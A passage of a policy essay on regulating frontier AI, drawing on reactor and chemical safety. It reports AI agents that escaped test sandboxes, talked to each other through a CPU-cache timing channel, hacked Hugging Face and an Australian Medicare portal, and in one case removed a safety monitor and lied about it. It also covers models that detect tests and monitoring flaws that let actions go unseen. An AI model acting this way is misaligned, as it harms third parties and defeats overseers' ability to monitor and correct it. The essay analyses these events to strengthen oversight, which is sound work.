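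This is a selective ban, and it is fairly easy to correct. Astra runs on computers that OpenAI controls or supervises, so the company can widen or narrow access as it learns. OpenAI warned that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that this includes work unrelated to cybersecurity.

For everyone else, protection depends largely on refusals and monitoring. OpenAI tested Astra with attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, and it refused 91.5 percent of them, compared with 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Suppose each attempt succeeds independently with the remaining probability. Someone attacking the earlier model would have better than even odds of at least one success after two attempts:

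1 − 0.59² ≈ 65 percent.

Against Astra it would take eight:

1 − 0.915⁸ ≈ 51 percent.

The real odds may be better or worse. The attempts are not independent, since a person's second attempt usually resembles the first. OpenAI also has separate programs that look for misuse and can cut off an account. But refusal alone cannot be relied on to stop repeated attempts.

OpenAI reported better results on unauthorized actions. It gave both models very hard or impossible cyber tasks and left the surrounding security systems open to attack as a temptation. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack those systems in 56 percent of the tests, and Astra never did. The difference is large enough to be real, but Astra's failure rate may not be zero. A hundred tests without an attack would still be compatible with a failure rate of 3 percent, by the same arithmetic that limits what can be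 inferred from a reactor record without accidents. Astra might also have recognized that it was being tested.

OpenAI withheld the intended successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it was less honest about what it had done and more inclined to exceed its instructions, according to a *Wall Street Journal* interview quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. One version's good behavior is therefore weak evidence about the next, and each version needs its own proof of good behavior.

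Releasing an agent also gives up much of its isolation, because customers want it to work on their computers and on the internet. OpenAI acknowledges that it relies more on the model's good behavior as it gives the model wider access. American reactor regulators made a similar change in 1967 and then had to anticipate every way an accident might start. OpenAI now faces the same task with Astra, although it has reduced the harm a failure could do by withholding the strongest functions.

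### Safety cases before training

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, note that safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop (which includes training) as well as to deploy.

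On September 28, 2026, OpenAI took up the idea for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model is rewarded for successful results. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* states that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any such run on a frontier model. The fullest account of the procedure comes from the Chinese journalist 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*:

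1. The training team argues that the run is safe, covering the model's behavior, its isolation and the monitoring.
2. Another team member writes a dissent that looks for holes in the argument, and the training team replies.
3. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case. Any one of them can veto the run.
4. If nobody acknowledges an urgent alert within a set time during the run, it pauses automatically.
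5. If someone discovers a new problem that could invalidate the case, such as a security flaw, a prepared plan pauses every affected run.

This is the closest thing in the industry to a burden of proof before training, and the dissent and the single veto help protect against wishful thinking. But it was incomplete. OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration and doubted that it could yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines covered neither internal use nor release, although in November OpenAI described reviews for both stages.

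thezvi thought the guidelines a great improvement but worried that they rely on listing risks one by one, as Rasmussen's analysts did with reactors. He also wanted any attempt by a model to misbehave to count as an incident, even if a safeguard stopped it. That would give developers warnings before anyone was harmed.

A more basic weakness is that everyone with a veto works for the company. OpenAI has invited staff from four outside organizations to assess its safety work, but their access is narrower than it had promised. One researcher told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

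No one had settled how good the evidence must be, either. On November 30, OpenAI proposed that all leading developers agree on limits and show that their safeguards are sufficient before crossing each one. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first limit would concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behavior. Agreeing on the test beforehand would avoid the gap left in the gene-splicing rules, but OpenAI left open who would enforce the limits. It also wants to measure progress partly by how well a model predicts text, and InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) relays a report that outsiders cannot verify the figures OpenAI has published.

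### The July attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never meant to release, could carry out cyberattacks. It had switched off the safeguards it uses in its products because they would have hidden the models' full abilities, so isolation was the main protection left.

The agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models and data. They were looking for answers to the test, and no one had instructed them to attack anyone. The following comparison comes from a technical report that OpenAI published in August.

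| What the protection depended on | What happened |
|---|---|
| The sandbox would keep agents off the internet | Agents found flaws in a shared internal service and reached the internet through it |
| Agents would work separately | They left one another messages and passed on what they had learned |
| Staff would recognize a serious warning | On June 27 an alert led them to the test, but they were advised that it need not stop |
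| Repairs in early July would close the gap | Testing resumed on July 7, and agents were on the internet again the next day |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasizes the missed warnings. The earliest clear one came 43 days before the escape in July. On May 26, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission.

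The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained passwords and some internal data, and copied four private collections of code. Nobody was hurt, and the harm was far below any company's definition of severe. Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had altered its public models or data, although the agents had gained the ability to change its private code, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. The damage was probably limited more by what the agents were looking for than by any barrier. One of Hugging Face's investigators told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

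Anthropic had similar failures. Anadolu Agency reported in July that three Anthropic models had breached three real organizations during cybersecurity tests, in some cases as early as April. Harmful software from one model ran on fifteen systems. Anthropic attributed the breaches to mistakes in setting up the tests. Two leading companies had therefore wrongly trusted the isolation of their tests at about the same time.

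A sandbox is a weaker barrier than a reactor's containment building, though these breaches do not show that containment is useless for AI. Engineers could calculate the highest pressure the building would face, whereas a sandbox has to hold a model whose capabilities the developer is still testing. The sandboxes also shared a service, so a flaw in it could defeat all of them at once, as the flood disabled the cooling systems at Fukushima.

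Under the second rule, OpenAI would have had to assume an escape and ask what would still limit the harm. What was missing was a monitor that somebody acted on. OpenAI later replayed the July activity through its new monitoring system, which raised an alarm about thirty minutes after the escape and more than thirty hours before the breach, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The company already knew what to look for, so the replay was an easier test than live monitoring would have been. In June, the test had continued because nobody thought it necessary to stop it. Staff must now stop a flagged process unless they can confirm within thirty minutes that the alarm is false, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

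OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has its own agents try to break out of their isolation. But METR and Redwood Research, another safety organization, found a flaw in monitoring that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI told them it had repaired the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not checked the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

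Hugging Face's defenses worked sooner than OpenAI's own. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that it had caught and contained an attack, though it did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity three days later. Hugging Face's staff tried to investigate with commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards could not distinguish them from attackers, so they had to run a freely available Chinese model on their own computers. OpenAI has since added Hugging Face to its program of trusted access for defenders.

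## Testing frontier AI models in order of risk

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of how dangerous they were, but developers cannot give up such tests, because they have no better way to find out what a model can do. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that would enable severe harm, such as taking over a company's network or guiding a beginner through making a virus. The following new rule translates prioritized testing for frontier AI:

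Before making a model more capable or giving it more users, tools or permissions, the developer ranks the harms the model could cause by severity and exposure, and tests for the most serious first. Someone the developer does not control checks the results.

Chemical regulators had tens of thousands of substances to choose among. Only a few companies build frontier models, so regulators could examine every model, but each might do harm in more ways than anyone can test. Regulators therefore have to rank the possible harms more than the models.

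Exposure to an AI model depends on how many people can use it, what tools it can operate and how long it runs unsupervised. The developer sets all of these and can change them in a day, so a risk ranking made before release may soon be outdated.

A regulator also has to decide whether to specify which tests developers must run. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) notes that specific rules are easier to enforce but go out of date and encourage box-ticking. It recommends starting mainly with broad principles, under close supervision by regulators and third parties, and making the requirements more specific over time. The rule above follows that advice by fixing when developers test and who checks, but leaving the choice of tests open.

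### Training computation as a ranking device

Lawmakers have mostly ranked models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's and New York's laws start at 10²⁶, ten times as many. Compute serves the same purpose as tonnage in European chemicals law, because a developer can calculate it before anyone has tested the model.

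Compute, like tonnage, is a rough guide to danger. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) explain in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* that compute predicts a model's average error on its training task fairly well, but not which abilities the model will acquire. OpenAI's o3, for example, solved over 25 percent of a set of hard mathematics problems, when earlier models had solved 2 percent.

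As developers use more compute, a fixed threshold also covers more and more models. According to Kolt and colleagues, the compute used to train models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and 2024. At that rate, developers using 10²⁵ operations would reach 10²⁶ in about a year and a half. But as training methods improve, a fixed threshold also misses increasingly capable models. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months. If that continued, after 27 months developers could match a model that had needed 10²⁶ operations using only 10²⁵, and the new model would fall below the American thresholds.

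Other devices have different blind spots.

| Ranking device | When the developer knows it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Better training methods, and extra computation when the model is used |
| Scores on short capability tests | During training | Abilities the tests fail to bring out |
| Users, tools and permissions | Before each change in access | Use of the model by someone who has stolen it |
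| The developer's revenue | At any time | Small companies with dangerous models |

Some laws combine them. California imposes its heavier duties only on developers with revenue above $500 million a year. The European Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold as a systemic risk, taking into account its abilities and number of users.

Compute is probably a good enough measure for deciding which models need testing at all, just as crude estimates were good enough to shorten the list of chemicals. But regulators cannot use it to decide whether to test first for cyberattacks or for help with biological weapons. For that, they need short tests of each ability, followed by longer and more realistic tests where the first results are worrying.

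### A simulated attack on a company

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) begins its cyber tests with "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete the expert-level exercises before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

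These exercises test one skill at a time, so AISI also built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones". An attack on it takes 32 steps, from surveying the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview could not finish a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial equipment. It got stuck on the ordinary computer systems, so the test showed little about its skill with the industrial ones.

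The simulation was easier than a real attack in some ways, because nobody was defending the network and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

AISI later tested a newer version of the same model, which finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10. The newer version's rise from three successes to six on "The Last Ones" is weak evidence of improvement, because two equally able models could differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. Finishing "Cooling Tower" at all is better evidence. AISI warned that a model's abilities can jump between versions without a new release, so a rule requiring tests only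 when a company launches a new model would miss such jumps.

Kolt and colleagues suggest that regulators tighten safety standards when interim tests reveal a dangerous ability, rather than wait for the full set of results. The harm from delay can multiply, while the cost of an extra safeguard usually grows only linearly. Their argument applies best to harms that spread quickly, such as an attack on software that many organizations use.

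### A trial with beginners in a laboratory

A model can score well on written biology questions without making anyone better at laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site ran a randomized trial with 153 novices to test whether AI models improved their laboratory work. The trial, published as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave one group access to AI models and the other only the internet. Both groups attempted laboratory tasks that together resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence.

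Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant.

The result is evidence against very large effects, but the trial was too small to rule out substantial ones. A standard calculation gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.2 to 2.8 for the ratio of the two success rates, so the result is consistent with the models nearly tripling a beginner's chances. The researchers would have needed about 320 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling.

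The trial also doesn't show how much AI would help people who already have some training, or a group with more time. Trials of this kind address the right question but are slow, like the two-year animal tests of chemicals. By the time the results appeared in early 2026, developers had released more capable models, and no published trial appears to have repeated the experiment with 2026 models.

### Tests that run out of difficulty

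METR rates AI agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. It first estimates how long each task takes a human expert, and then fits a curve to the agent's successes and failures. Put simply, the agent's chance of completing a task that takes an expert *t* hours is

*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *h* is the agent's "50 percent time horizon", the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and *b* measures how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer.

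METR has too few long tasks to measure the best agents reliably. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228, of which 31 would take a person eight hours or more and none would take more than 30. The best agents now complete so many of these tasks that there are few failures left to fit a curve to. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

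Even below that limit, the estimates are often uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. METR (2026) found that other reasonable curve shapes would lower recent models' 50 percent horizons by up to 35 percent and could double the horizons at which they succeed 80 percent of the time. An agent's horizon also depends on the kind of work. Horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, according to METR (2026).

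A 50 percent success rate may be the wrong standard for dangerous tasks, because an attacker who can keep trying may be satisfied with one success in twenty. If *b* is 1, the agent succeeds one time in twenty on tasks nineteen times as long as its 50 percent horizon. With a horizon of 16 hours, those tasks would take an expert about 300 hours, ten times as long as METR's longest task. So the abilities that matter most for safety may be far beyond what the tests measure.

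### When a harmless score misleads

Testers may also fail to bring out a model's full ability, a problem they call under-elicitation. An agent may do better with clearer instructions, other tools or more time. In AISI's simulations, each model could use up to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. Mythos Preview's results were still improving at that limit, so it would probably have scored higher with more tokens.

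Short deadlines make the problem worse. In 2025, METR had relatively little time to test OpenAI's o3 before its release. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reports that METR expected more effort to raise o3's scores and believed that testing before release "is not a sufficient risk management strategy by itself".

A model may also recognize that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would. In one experimental OpenAI training run published in 2025, the rate at which the model showed this awareness rose from 2 to 20.6 percent. Researchers usually detect it by reading the model's written reasoning, so they would miss cases in which the model recognized the test but did not mention it there.

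The size of this distortion depends on which tests the model recognizes. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 percent of real situations but never when it realizes it is being tested. If it recognizes a random 20.6 percent of tests, testers will still measure a rate of about 8 percent. But if it recognizes nearly all the tests that offer a serious temptation, because those look the most artificial, testers may measure a rate near zero.

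Tests can also be too simple. Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that Anthropic argued, in a paper published on November 13, 2026, that single questions and refusal rates may not reveal how a model behaves over a long conversation. A model might refuse a request at first and then comply after the user gradually changes the context. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it was very difficult to make sure test results reveal much outside the specific settings tested.

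These weaknesses nearly all make a model look safer than it is. When Mythos Preview took over a simulated network, it proved that it could do so, at least against an undefended target. If it had failed, the reason might have been a small budget or poor instructions. Regulators can therefore be more confident in tightening a precaution after a dangerous result than in relaxing one after a reassuring result. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test, which was not a concern for the biologists who fed K-12 bacteria to volunteers.

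### Outsiders inside the companies

The companies that build the models still do most of the testing. A developer knows its model best, but it loses money if a bad result delays a release. Pesticide makers had a similar conflict of interest when they chose and paid the testing laboratories, one of which fabricated data.

OpenAI has supported independent evaluations of early versions of its models since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 it arranged outside tests in areas including cyberattacks, deception and laboratory planning. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies shared their most capable internal models along with the models' written reasoning. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, regardless of model releases, which suits the risk from internal use. But METR could disclose non-public information only with the companies' approval.

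In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to go further and admit "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside a company with access like an employee's. These evaluators could watch a model develop and question the people building it. More than 100 researchers then signed a letter, quoted in AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, about what independence would require. They wrote that, at a minimum, an evaluator should not be owned by a frontier AI company, have other significant business with one, or accept payment that depends on its findings.

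Anthropic's first choice seems to fail that test. On September 18 it named the consulting firm Accenture, whose work it will pay for directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic and Accenture already had a joint business group. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledged that there was no settled system for funding such work and no standard for what evaluators should see or report.

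Anthropic and OpenAI were also seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as October 5, according to sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. The companies said they worried that evaluators might reveal trade secrets, but readers may need the same information to judge a model's risk.

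By the end of November, the main arrangements with nonprofit evaluators and research groups looked like this:

| Evaluator and company | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff, with tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk teams | No prior approval; Anthropic can remove only limited categories of information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, with selected models, training data and researchers | Two reports; OpenAI may request removal of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable |
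| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models and selected internal tests | Nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |

METR's position at Anthropic is the strongest of these. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that METR is allowed to say publicly what kind of information Anthropic removed and whether METR agrees with the removal. METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, but critics question its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

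METR's reviews also suggest that access matters. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. METR had extensive non-public data for a second review in November, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. The rule requires this kind of outside review, in which the reviewer can publish its disagreement with the developer.

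OpenAI's terms are narrower. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides on any request for more access. Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI refuses and give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. According to NPR, Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company has not approved in advance. A researcher quoted in the same report said that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages.

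METR is also working at OpenAI, where it will look for misbehavior in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. The fourth group, Goodfire, will study how models work internally during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) considered this work closer to contract work than to independent assessment, though he welcomed the program as a whole.

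Employees must also feel free to talk, because evaluators cannot learn much from people who are afraid to. In October OpenAI fired three people for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed that. One of the two reported that former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

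The outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack also had only six days on site in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

### Audits in law

All these arrangements are voluntary, including the accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026, which calls for an outside auditor or evaluator. The companies choose the evaluators and can end the arrangements.

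The EU code of practice, also voluntary, asks developers to use independent external evaluators unless a model is similar to one already judged safe or the developer cannot find anyone qualified. California requires large developers to disclose how much outsiders took part in their assessments, but they can comply by reporting that none did. The state's registry of auditors would make it easier to find qualified people, but would not by itself require companies to give them access to their systems. Illinois has gone further and will require audits from 2028.

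## Learning from AI incidents and revising the rules

Audits and tests will miss some dangers, so regulators also need a way to learn from what goes wrong and to change the rules afterwards. Four new rules translate the last two steps of intelligent trial and error for frontier AI:

1. The developer reports every incident and every serious near miss by a fixed deadline. It tells the regulator and anyone whose systems or people the model affected.
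2. Someone the developer does not control investigates the serious cases and publishes the findings.
3. For each safeguard, the developer states in advance what evidence would tighten it and what would loosen it.
4. The regulator reviews the rules on a schedule, whether or not there has been a scare.

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but didn't. One occurred before the Three Mile Island accident, when a valve stuck open at Davis-Besse. OpenAI had a similar warning in May 2026, about six weeks before the escape that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

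But a regulator that received every near miss might overlook the important ones, as the NRC overlooked Davis-Besse. OpenAI has searched billions of its agents' past runs for misbehavior. If one run in a million were reportable, each billion runs would produce a thousand reports. A workable rule might require a separate report only when an agent entered a system without permission, disabled a safeguard or got past all but the last barrier. The developer could send a periodic count of the other near misses.

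### What the law counts as an incident

California and New York define a "critical safety incident" in the same words (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025; New York State Senate, *S. 8828*). The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) covers more kinds of harm.

| | California | New York, from January 1, 2027 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control; harm from a catastrophe; a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe | The same | Death; serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights |
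| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has good reason to believe, that an incident occurred | 2 to 15 days after the developer learns of its model's involvement, depending on the harm; 5 days for a cybersecurity breach |
| Who receives the report | The state's Office of Emergency Services | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
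| What the public sees | A yearly summary without names, from 2027 | A yearly summary without names, from 2028 | The code's incident rules require no publication |
| Near misses | No duty to report | No duty to report | Developers include any relevant data in reports on serious incidents |

Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

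The states' definition leaves out a great deal. If thieves copied a frontier model's weights, the developer would not have to report the theft until it had led to a death, an injury or a catastrophe, and by then nobody could recall the copies. The EU code requires the developer to report such a theft within five days.

The New York legislature's earlier bill also covered incidents that only demonstrated a higher risk of serious harm, according to TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul proposed giving companies 15 days to report and covering only incidents that had definitely taken place. The final version, which she signed in March 2026, kept the legislature's 72-hour deadline but adopted California's definition of an incident.

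The EU code also requires more detail about causes. A developer must analyze the root cause of an incident, update the authorities at least every four weeks until it is resolved, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The code is voluntary, but the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's underlying duties since August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

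Both states exempt incident reports from their public records laws. Confidentiality can encourage candor, which was its purpose at INPO, the reactor operators' institute, but INPO also warned other plants about the mishaps it learned of. State officials may share an AI report with other government bodies but have no duty to warn other developers. A yearly summary without names would do little to help a developer find the same flaw in its own sandbox.

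California also has no systematic way to check that companies comply. In its critique *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group ARI expects enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. It may be hard to tell which companies the law covers. In January 2026, LawAI could name only one publicly known "large frontier developer", OpenAI, in *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026).

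### The Medicare portal

On June 19, 2026, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of a public model was researching medical spending in Australia. It failed to get non-public data from a government health institute, then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance program. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the aftermath from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November.

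| Date in 2026, Australian time | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| August 12 | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the breach after searching old runs | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia, which runs Medicare, keeps for tips from the public | 83 |
| September 11 | The agency's cybersecurity staff notice the email | 84 |
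| September 15 | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
| September 19 | The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials have learned of the breach | 92 |

The damage seems to have been small. The agent read parts of the server's program files and settings, listed other files, and created a test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records. The public learned of the breach later in September. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticized OpenAI's response.

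OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had waited to understand more of the facts. He said it had learned that it was "better to inform even with partial information", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

California's law would probably not have required a report, because the breach injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, and the published accounts do not suggest that the agent deceived OpenAI. New York's law, had it been in force, would probably not have required one either. If the authorities considered the breach serious, the EU code would have required OpenAI to report it by August 17, more than three weeks before the company emailed Services Australia.

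However, that report would have gone to Brussels. If a developer's model breaks into an organization's systems, none of the three sets of incident rules requires the developer to tell that organization, which is usually the one that can fix the vulnerability. The first new rule therefore includes this duty.

A reporting deadline would have shortened only part of the delay. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and, after documenting it, 29 days to report it. All three deadlines start when the developer learns of an incident, so a company that rarely searches its records gets more time to report. Regulators should therefore also set a deadline for searching those records. OpenAI told the inquiry's members that it would welcome mandatory reporting. By then it was spending more than $500,000 a day on its search. At that rate, a year's search would cost about $180 million, which is less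 than 1 percent of revenue for a company that takes in more than $20 billion a year.

The search found many incidents besides the Medicare breach. OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations of incidents involving its agents and has confirmed that agents accessed data on at least five Australian government websites. Anthropic told the same inquiry that it knew of no such cases involving Australian government sites.

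### The pauses of August and September

OpenAI also tightened its own precautions after the Hugging Face attack. On August 18, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. The pause was partial, and *Path to Astra* explains that OpenAI stopped deployment-focused reinforcement learning for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until August 28.

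On September 20, twenty-three days after that restart, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The August improvements had evidently left at least one way out. This time OpenAI went further and said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, the Associated Press reported.

On September 28 Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model exceeded its instructions in internal tests. This was the best of OpenAI's decisions that summer and fall because the company acted on a test before the public could use the model, whereas the pauses came after agents had already escaped.

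Anthropic also tightened its precautions after breaches by its own models. In an August 31 post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Halting evaluations reduces one danger but also cuts off a source of information, so it makes sense only as a temporary measure.

### The evidence for restarting

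OpenAI resumed training on October 1, after an 11-day pause. During the pause, it had teams of its own agents try to break out of their isolated environments. Some escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI repaired the flaws and reported that it had found no route "that agents could trivially exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors".

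This claim does not rule out a difficult route that an agent could conceal, or an easy one that the monitors would notice only once the agent was online. The exercise was also limited to what the September agents could find. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* notes that more capable models might discover other weaknesses.

Besides making the repairs, OpenAI now trains its frontier models on stored copies of web pages instead of the live internet. The exercise also exposed a dangerous flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites use. The Straits Times reported that Brotli's developers had fixed the underlying error in February without knowing it was a security problem, but had not released a new version.

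Agents communicated even while offline. One changed what was stored in a processor's fast memory, and another, on a separate virtual machine, read the message by timing how long data took to load. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI goes offline; agents still talk via CPU cache*, which summarizes other outlets' reporting, adds that OpenAI now monitors for this and that a GPT-6 Astra agent removed a safety monitor during internal coding work, then lied about it. The lie comes close to California's fourth kind of incident, in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. But the developer would have to report the deception only if it showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which the developer is the first to judge.

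OpenAI says it will keep frontier training offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but it doesn't specify a test for this. The third new rule would require OpenAI to say now what result would be good enough. For example, it might promise to restore access only after outsiders had run 300 escape attempts with its most capable model and none had succeeded. By the arithmetic used for reactor accidents, that result would show with 95 percent confidence only that fewer than 1 attempt in 100 succeeds. OpenAI would therefore still need its monitors, but everyone would know what it had to demonstrate.

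### What outside investigators could publish

METR's August report on the Hugging Face attack showed why an outside investigation is useful. It found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined in, and that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. Hiding the answers more carefully to prevent another attack would not remove that aim.

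METR and Redwood Research also examined OpenAI's monitoring between July 21 and August 11. Each sent one researcher, who worked under escort on computers that never left the building. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the two groups could not independently disclose what it had removed.

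The reviewers published the summary on October 22, more than ten weeks after the review ended. OpenAI had restarted training twice in the meantime, so the public could not take the flaws they had found into account when judging either decision. One of the flaws might have let Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, bypass security limits and act with all of its user's permissions. The review covered the monitoring system as it stood on July 21, and OpenAI was already expanding it, so some of the criticism may have been out of date by October. The summary would have been more useful if published earlier, so the second new rule should set a deadline for the investigator's report as well as the developer's.

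### Anthropic's dropped pledge

Precautions also became looser in 2026. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, took effect on February 24 and dropped the earlier pledge to pause when safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, and that the company wanted to avoid slowing its development.

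The argument for the change is that a pause by one company may do no good if its rivals carry on. Suppose a company stops, and a fraction *f* of its users switch to a rival whose model is *k* times as dangerous per user. The pause then reduces total harm only if

*fk* < 1.

If the rival's model is twice as dangerous, the pause backfires once more than half the users switch.

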